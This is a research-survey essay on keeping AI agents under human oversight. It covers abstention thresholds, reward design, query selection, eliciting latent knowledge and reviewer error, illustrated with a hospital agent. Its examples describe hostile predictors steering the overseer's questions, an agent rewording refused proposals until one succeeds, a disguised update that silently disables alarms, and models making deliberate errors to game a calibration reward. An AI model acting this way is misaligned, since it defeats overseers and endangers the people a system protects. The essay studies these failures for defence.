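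A judge can also look for missing information before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had language models decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. An unsure judge searched the web and tried again, then abstained if it was still unsure. With a permitted error of 20%, one judge's coverage on a set of real search queries rose from 7% to 82%. But with a permitted error of 5%, coverage on the same questions stayed at or near zero for every judge tested. Searching made judges more uncertain in between 14% and 29% of cases.

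The hospital agent could use the same idea. The director refused a routine restart because a surgeon needed the machine that afternoon. The agent would have learned this by checking the operating schedule, without a query.

The proof of this design's guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the calibration searches through many pairs and keeps the one with the most coverage. The main results do not use the stricter version that corrects for this search. The experiment also did not measure agreement with an overseer, because the labels came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, and the evaluation excluded the cases "for human review".

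### Tests under distribution shift

Some of these methods have held up under mild changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their chain on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met every target in more than 90% of splits, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months. Most of the top results had changed, but the old thresholds kept the error below the target. Both tests used the same kind of questions as before, so neither resembles the case where an agent starts proposing new kinds of action.

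Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested larger changes on small language models that choose among fixed options. The new tasks included sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and handling requests that none of the options fitted. The researchers permitted an error of 10% and counted how often the selective error exceeded it in 27 tests:

| Method | Tests over the limit |
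|---|---|
| Learned error score with a calibrated threshold | 3–5 |
| Highest option probability with a calibrated threshold | 5–15 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 9–14 |

The learned score predicts errors from several signals, including the model's probabilities and whether its answer changes when the options are reordered. It did fairly well, given that the procedure allows a 10% chance of failure even without any shift, or about 3 failures in 27 tests. But Saeed and colleagues had fitted the score partly on two other shifted tasks, and they state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

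They deliberately left distance from the training data out of the score. Greater distance was associated with more errors on some new tasks, but on others the model did well on questions far from its training data, or gave confident wrong answers to questions that looked familiar. They used distance to choose which threshold to apply, but this made little difference.

A simpler check was more useful. It compares how often the model gives each answer in a window of 50 cases with how often it usually does. It detected 95–99% of changes in the frequency of the correct answers, which detectors based on confidence or internal features had missed. A hospital could monitor how often its approval model approves actions in the same way, but one forbidden action among hundreds of routine ones would not change the rate noticeably.

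Another possible repair is to correct the judge's probabilities for the new task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no procedure can guarantee an accurate correction without labels from that task or further assumptions. This is because two tasks can look identical except in their true verdicts, and any correction will be off by at least 0.25 on average for one of them. In their experiments with automatically labelled answers, a correction carried over from another task had a harm rate of 0.34, while one fitted to 16 labelled cases from the new task had a rate of 0.09. A handful of queries to the overseer about a new kind of action could therefore help a great deal, but the system must first notice that the kind is new.

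### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Instead of adding a threshold afterwards, developers can train a language model to abstain. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, describe a 2025 method, TruthRL, that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model would be right with probability $p$, the expected reward for answering is

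$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p-1,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5. The reward therefore teaches the model to abstain when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

A threshold of 0.5 is much too low for dangerous actions, but a larger penalty for wrong answers can raise it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that penalizes a wrong answer by $t/(1-t)$. Answering is then better than abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $t$. A threshold of 99.9%, as in the hospital calculation, requires a penalty of 999.

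Another option is to have the model state its confidence $c$ that its answer is correct, and reward it for the accuracy of that confidence. This can encourage deliberate errors. Suppose the reward is $-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If an honest attempt has a 50% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 0.5, which earns −0.25. The model can earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues observed this kind of deliberate error. Adding 1 to the reward for correct answers removes the incentive, because the honest attempt then earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

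Pan and colleagues adjust the incentive to abstain according to each question's difficulty. During training, the model produces eight responses to a question, and $\hat p$ is the share of non-abstaining responses that are correct. The method adds $1-2\hat p$ to the training signal for abstaining. If one attempt in five is correct, abstaining gets a bonus of 0.6, and if four in five are correct, it gets a penalty of 0.6. This strengthens the incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones, but the break-even point remains 0.5. The method did better than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, which is weak evidence of an improvement given only one training run per method.

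Some methods reward a model for consistency. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had a model invent tasks it considered feasible or infeasible, judge each one eight times, and earn reward for agreeing with itself. Without outside labels, two models improved at recognising unanswerable questions, with scores rising from 56.1 to 63.1 and from 62.2 to 68.3 out of 100. The models also began to invent tasks with telltale keywords that made agreement easy, and the researchers had to filter these out. This reward would not correct a model that approves switching off the monitoring all eight times, because its judgements are perfectly consistent.

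### Whether abstention carries over

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on three others. Their method, FISCORE, samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning. It rewards the model for saying "sure" when an answer's group has at least five members and "unsure" otherwise, and adds a separate reward for correct answers. They compared it with R-Tuning, which trains a model on examples where "I don't know" replaces the answer to questions it got wrong. The scores, out of 100, combine answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones:

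| Questions | R-Tuning | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Same set as in training | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 49.5 | 70.8 |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 43.5 | 61.3 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 39.5 | 62.3 |

These figures are for one model, Llama3-8B, and a second model showed a similar pattern. R-Tuning was better on familiar questions and much worse on unfamiliar ones, so results on the training task are a poor guide to how well abstention carries over. It failed mainly by abstaining too much. The original model answered 65.3% of the science questions correctly, but only 14.6% after R-Tuning. An approval model with this fault would send the overseer far too many queries but approve few forbidden actions by mistake.

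All four sets contain short factual questions, so the shift between them is smaller than the shift from routine maintenance to disabling a safeguard. FISCORE's confidence signal also depends on the model's answers varying on questions it cannot answer correctly. If all ten samples contain the same mistake, the signal rewards high confidence, and only the reward for correct answers offsets this. Nobody can supply that reward for a kind of action missing from the training data.

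### Noticing missing information and answering anyway

A model may recognise that it lacks information and still give a verdict. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave reasoning models questions with an essential fact removed. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning recognised the problem and whether its final answer abstained. Both models in the table had already had reinforcement learning on such questions:

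| Model | Recognised the missing information | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Before this training, the models had abstained on only 21.1% and 18.6% of the questions. Training helped a great deal, but a gap of 12 to 14 percentage points remained. The models often noticed the problem but kept reasoning, filled in the missing fact with an assumption, and answered.

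Gu and colleagues reduced the gap by making the model first decide whether the question is answerable. If it writes "unanswerable", it has to stop reasoning and abstain. They report that models trained this way abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where the models had recognised missing information. The method doesn't help when the model fails to notice that information is missing.

An approval model that reasons in words could have the same fault. It might note that the request to delete duplicate scans does not specify whether copies exist, assume they do, and approve. A designer could require the model to answer separately whether the description is sufficient, and have ordinary software send the request to the director whenever the answer is no.

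## Which questions reach the overseer, and what the answers are worth

A threshold separates the actions an agent can decide on alone from those it must ask about, but a busy agent may have far more questions than its overseer can answer. The system then has to choose the questions whose answers would improve it most. Even a well-chosen question is of little use if the overseer cannot tell what the action would do.

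### One check for 100,000 predictions

Paul Christiano posed an extreme form of the problem of choosing questions. A powerful predictor imitates a person by answering $N = 100{,}000$ questions a day, and the person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The aim is to limit the number of bad days, even if the predictor's errors are as damaging as an adversary could make them. The problem is hard even though the questions come from the same distribution every day.

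Christiano measures errors by log loss, which is $-\log_2 p$ if the predictor gave probability $p$ to the person's actual answer. He assumes that some good predictor exists, and that any other predictor is also acceptable if its expected loss over a day is less than 1 bit above the good one's. Over any sequence of checked questions, the powerful predictor's total loss is at most $R = 10$ bits more than the good one's.

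Checking one random question each day gives a very weak guarantee. On a bad day, the predictor's expected excess loss over all $N = 100{,}000$ questions is at least 1 bit, so a random question contributes at least $1/N$ of a bit on average. The excess loss on checked questions totals at most $R$ bits, so the expected number of bad days is at most $N \times R$, which is a million days, or about 2,700 years.

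A well-chosen question can eliminate a hostile model much faster than random checking. Suppose the predictor gives equal weight to an accurate model of the person and to a hostile model that differs from it on one question in 100,000. The person's answer to that question would eliminate the hostile model, but random checking would take 100,000 days on average to ask it.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, the smaller of $2^R$ and $N$. His hard case has about a thousand equally likely models. If there are 1,024, one is correct and each of the others gets one question wrong, a different question for each model. The predictor then gives each wrong answer a probability of only 0.1%, but if it samples its answers from these probabilities, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error a day. Each check eliminates only one model, and the daily chance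 of an error stays at 50% or more until only the correct model is left. Christiano would be satisfied with a limit of $2^R$ bad days, or any limit that does not depend on $N$.

If the predictor kept an explicit set of hypotheses, with at least a thousandth of them as good as the good predictor, ordinary version-space elimination would already keep the number of bad days to about 1,000. Each day the system would ask the question on which the hypotheses disagreed most. A neural network instead gives one blended answer, and nobody can see which hypotheses contributed to it.

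In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano added that efficient learning algorithms would probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, so keeping enough other hypotheses for comparison could greatly increase the computation needed for each prediction. Kosoy thought efficient algorithms could probably evaluate several plausible hypotheses at once.

### Finding the worst answers

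An obvious idea is to have the predictor generate the question it expects to answer worst. If it answers badly, the correction teaches it a lot. If it answers well but would have failed on some other question, it has misjudged its own performance, and training can correct that too. Progress in the second case may be exponentially slower, which is where the figure of $2^R$ comes from.

The difficulty is that "badly" has to mean worse than the good predictor, which nobody has available for comparison. The hospital director's answers to two requests show why the predictor's own loss is a poor substitute:

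| Request | Predicted chance of approval | Good predictor's figure | Director's answer | Loss | Excess over good predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicate scans (vague) | 55% | 55% | reject | 1.15 bits | 0 |
| Copy files by an unlogged route | 50% | 1% | reject | 1.00 bits | 0.99 bits |

The loss is higher on the vague request, but no predictor could have done better, so the model would learn almost nothing from the overseer's answer. Disagreement within an ensemble is one estimate of how far the model's loss is above that of the best possible predictor, but it misses errors that all the ensemble's members share. Christiano found that none of the standard measures for choosing questions seemed to work in the worst case.

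The same problem appears in practice when designers use confidence to decide which cases need a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority of human raters on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the deception questions, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than guessing.

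Christiano also described a harder, tree-structured version of his problem. Someone estimating how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits might ask the predictor how many begin with 10 and how many with 11, then split each group again. Each string of up to 100 digits has its own question, which makes about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ questions. A day counts as bad if the predictor would answer any question badly, even if nobody asks it.

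Mistakes can spread up the tree because each answer is a prediction of what the person would conclude from the answers below it. If the predictor gives an absurdly large number for primes that begin with 100100, and also predicts that it will do so, the error raises the estimate at every level above. The same could happen to a director who judged a large software migration by asking a predictor about its parts, and about the parts of those parts. Random checking is hopeless with this many questions, and Christiano thought an impossibility result here would seriously challenge systems that bootstrap in this way.

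### Questions that a hostile predictor can choose

Searching for questions on which the predictors disagree can also turn up harmful ones. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor considers a set of predictors in which one is good, the rest may be hostile, and nobody knows which is which. A hostile predictor can match the good one on every question except a strange one that would do harm if asked. A search for disagreement would find this question and put it to the overseer. In the hospital, it might be a message written to trick the director into revealing a password.

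As in KWIK learning, Taylor's refinement asks only about questions that come up anyway. The system answers each question before seeing the next, and asks the overseer only if the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly. A hostile predictor can still wait for a particular question and then disagree, so it can influence which questions reach the overseer, but it cannot write them. Taylor argues that this gives the predictor little power, because a question that arises naturally is unlikely to be harmful if the rest of the system is sound. An approval model may not meet that condition, since the agent writes the proposals that the overseer reads. If the agent rewords refused proposals until one succeeds, it shapes the questions itself, and Taylor's scheme does not prevent this.

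The predictors may also disagree at a moment when the system cannot wait for an answer. Taylor's partial solution is to search for contested questions that are likely to come up later and ask them early. The search must be weak, meaning it should not examine the predictors' internals or consider a huge number of possibilities. Choosing one of 16 upcoming questions lets a hostile predictor control at most 4 bits of what the overseer reads, while a search through a billion would allow about 30.

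Waiting for an answer may be unsafe. Kosoy's analysis assumes that asking the user never turns safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, an assumption Kosoy says "can and should be questioned". Christiano worried that well-behaved systems might all stop at the same time. For example, a cyberattack on the hospital could make every agent abstain within the same minute, when the director has the least time to answer.

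### When the overseer cannot see what an action does

All these schemes assume that the person's answer is right. Suppose the hospital agent proposes a supplier's software update that is reversible and logged. The update also changes a setting so that the monitoring software stops raising alarms. The director would refuse if this were obvious, but approves because the change is one line among thousands. More time and attention might not help, because the director may not know what the setting does.

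A richer hypothesis class does not solve this problem. Let the learner's rules cover reversibility (R), logging (L) and disabling the monitoring (M), and include the true rule, R∧L∧¬M:

| Stage | Surviving rules | Output for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Before the query | R, L, R∧L, R∨L, R∧L∧¬M | ⊥ |
| After the director approves | R, L, R∧L, R∨L | approve |

The learner abstained when it should have, but the director's mistaken answer eliminated the only correct rule. Enumeration never restores a rule, so the learner will approve every later update of this kind without asking.

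Novelty detectors may not flag these updates either, because the updates are familiar inputs once the records contain enough of them. An ensemble trained on the records agrees about them. A calibration set labelled by the director shows no errors, because the approval model correctly predicts the director's verdict, even though that verdict is wrong. The mentor guarantees do not help either, since the overseer would also have installed the update.

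*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence that they are likely to approve. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video, the model must represent the tampering somewhere, although nobody can see it in the video.

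They propose adding a "reporter" that answers questions using the prediction model's internal state. It could do so in two ways. A *direct translator* converts what the model represents into an answer, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. In the hospital, a reporter might answer the question "Will the alarms still work?" as follows:

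| Action | Truth | Director's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine restart | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Openly described shutdown | no | no | no | no |
| Disguised update | no | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of action, both reporters fit them perfectly, so the data don't favour the translator. If the data also include disguised updates with the director's labels, even a few mistaken labels make training favour the simulator. Suppose 20 of 10,000 labels are wrong in this way and both reporters are always 99% confident. The translator's total log loss is then about 133 bits higher than the simulator's, which makes the data $2^{133}$ times as probable under the simulator.

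An approval model trained to predict the director's verdicts is a human simulator by design, and making it more accurate does not turn it into a translator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that the problem remains even if every answer in training is correct. They represent the environment as a diagram of causes and effects, in which developers can observe only some variables and cannot base feedback directly on the rest. Their theorem states that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, because it may instead produce one that simulates the evaluation. The theorem does not show that simulation is likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings.

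Better labels can still rule out some simulators. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. A hospital security team could disguise a change to the alarms and record what it had done. These labels would penalise a reporter that copied the director's beliefs, but not one that worked out what the best-informed human could discover. The latter would fail only when an agent exploited something that no human understood. Christiano and colleagues treat this failure as decisive because they want a method that works in the worst case. The labels would still be valuable for a director who does not know what one setting does.

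### How often reviewers miss errors

Recent experiments suggest reviewers often miss errors even when somebody else knows the right answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They tended to agree less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, but often left their own ratings unchanged. A bare approval or rejection may therefore hide an overseer's doubts.

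People also defer to systems they believe are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and an artificial language, and let them question a language model that was right 75% of the time. After these conversations, the participants were right 71% of the time. On average, they moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, although less than when it was right. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones. Both studies used models from 2023. With a more accurate model, people would have fewer errors to catch, but probably also more reason to defer.

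Unlike random slips, errors of this kind follow a pattern that a model can learn. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a strong model can sometimes ignore its teacher's scattered mistakes, because the intended behaviour is a simpler explanation of the data. A habit such as rewarding agreement or approving any update that looks routine is also simple, and learning it reduces the training loss.

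### Breaking questions into parts

A director who cannot judge a whole update might be able to judge its parts. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was least confident about. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, sent the ones it was unsure about to people, and combined all the answers. Compared with people who worked without help, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on any of the three deception tasks. The 191 questions came from eight sources, so the figure for each source rests on few examples.

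The model's choice of subtasks explains the deception result. When a conversation concerned gardening, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice. It never created one about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The hospital's update could go wrong in the same way. The director might correctly confirm that the supplier signed the package, that the servers have enough space and that the change is reversible, without being asked about the alarms.

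Smaller questions may also receive less scrutiny. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve nearly every individual permission request but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. This gap suggests that users engage more with a plan than with its separate steps. It does not show that they catch more dangers, because they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Christiano and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Even if AI assistants break problems down honestly and explain everything they can, training may give the agent knowledge that would take far more computation to explain than it took to acquire. They compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second network might take much more computation to train. This worst-case argument gives little reason for concern about a single line in a settings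 file.

### Assisted evaluation

Help from an AI system can improve human verdicts, depending on what the system shows people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to fact-check 1,918 AI-written sentences. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the human majority was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

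Showing people the search results and quotations that the checker had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of the difficult sentences. When they also saw the checker's verdict and confidence, they relied on the checker too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and help that steered them towards an answer became harmful.

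Xu and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. On the questions where the model was least confident, people working without help were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised human accuracy to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. The two studies are consistent, because routing a question to a person helps only if the person is better at it than the model. People were better on the difficult sentences in Jain and colleagues' test, but not on the questions here.

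Showing people arguments for more than one answer can reduce their deference to a model. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study who read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, though not overall. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people choosing which legal provision applied to illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations with an "evaluative" design, which helps people weigh the options instead of defending one recommendation. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with the evaluative design.

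These findings favour showing the hospital's director the changed setting and its documentation instead of a message that the update is 97% likely to be safe. Something still has to find that setting among thousands of lines, and if the assistant was trained on the director's past verdicts, it may have learned to ignore it.

### Modelling the overseer's beliefs

Another reply accepts that the overseer will be mistaken and tries to interpret the mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and people who thought it had grasped the ball gave positive feedback. A designer who knows what those people believed can still infer from their feedback that they wanted the ball grasped.

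In their theory, an action has a list of features $\lambda$, the overseer believes that it has features $b$, and the overseer values each feature according to a list of weights $w$. The overseer's score is $b \cdot w$, but the action's true value is $\lambda \cdot w$. With features for reversible, logged and disabling the monitoring, the hospital's records might look like this:

| Action | True features | Believed features | Director's score |
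|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Disguised update | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Openly described shutdown | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | −8 |

A learner that saw only the first two rows and matched scores to true features would conclude that the director does not mind losing the monitoring. If it matched scores to believed features instead, it would find that neither row gives any information about the third weight. The last row shows that this weight is −10, so the true value of the disguised update is −8.

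If the director had never judged an action that seemed to disable the monitoring, the third weight could have any value. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the believed features span all the combinations that can occur, much as a linear KWIK learner can predict only within the span of its past inputs.

The method requires knowing both what the director believes and what the action actually does. Lang and Forré relax the first requirement. They show that a broader model can replace the exact model of the director's beliefs if it can represent everything the exact model can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building the broader model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this. The second requirement brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the learner must find out that the disguised update disables the alarms.

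Harris and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea. They attached a description of the evaluator to each training example, then asked the trained model to behave as it would for a better evaluator. In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. After ordinary training, it accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. When they labelled the examples by how easily the evaluator was swayed, then asked the model to respond as it would to the strictest kind, it accepted 21.6% on average. But in three of the nine training runs, the model still habitually agreed with the user.

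In a test of political even-handedness, training on biased articles lowered the model's score from 82.0% to 49.8%. With the labels, it scored 64.8%, recovering just under half of the loss. In both tests, the researchers had built the evaluator's bias themselves and could describe it accurately. Someone would have to discover the director's blind spots before labeling them in this way.

### Refusing by default

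The simplest reply is to forbid any action whose effects the overseer cannot verify. Christiano and colleagues accept that rejecting incomprehensible plans would avoid the risk, but they worry that such plans may turn out to be very effective, giving somebody a strong incentive to use them anyway.

Whether this policy is worthwhile for the hospital depends on what share of unverifiable actions is harmful. With the earlier penalties of 10 units for a needless refusal and 1,000 for a forbidden action, refusing has the lower expected penalty if more than about 1% of these actions are forbidden. The director's past verdicts can't be used to estimate this percentage, because they record harmful updates as acceptable. An estimate would have to come from incidents, independent audits or tests in an isolated copy of the system.

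The rule also needs a trigger. If it applies only when the director admits they don't understand a proposal, the disguised update will pass, because the director thinks it is routine. A stricter rule would block every update unless a separate test had confirmed that the alarms still worked afterwards. That would stop this update, but only because somebody had thought to test the alarms.
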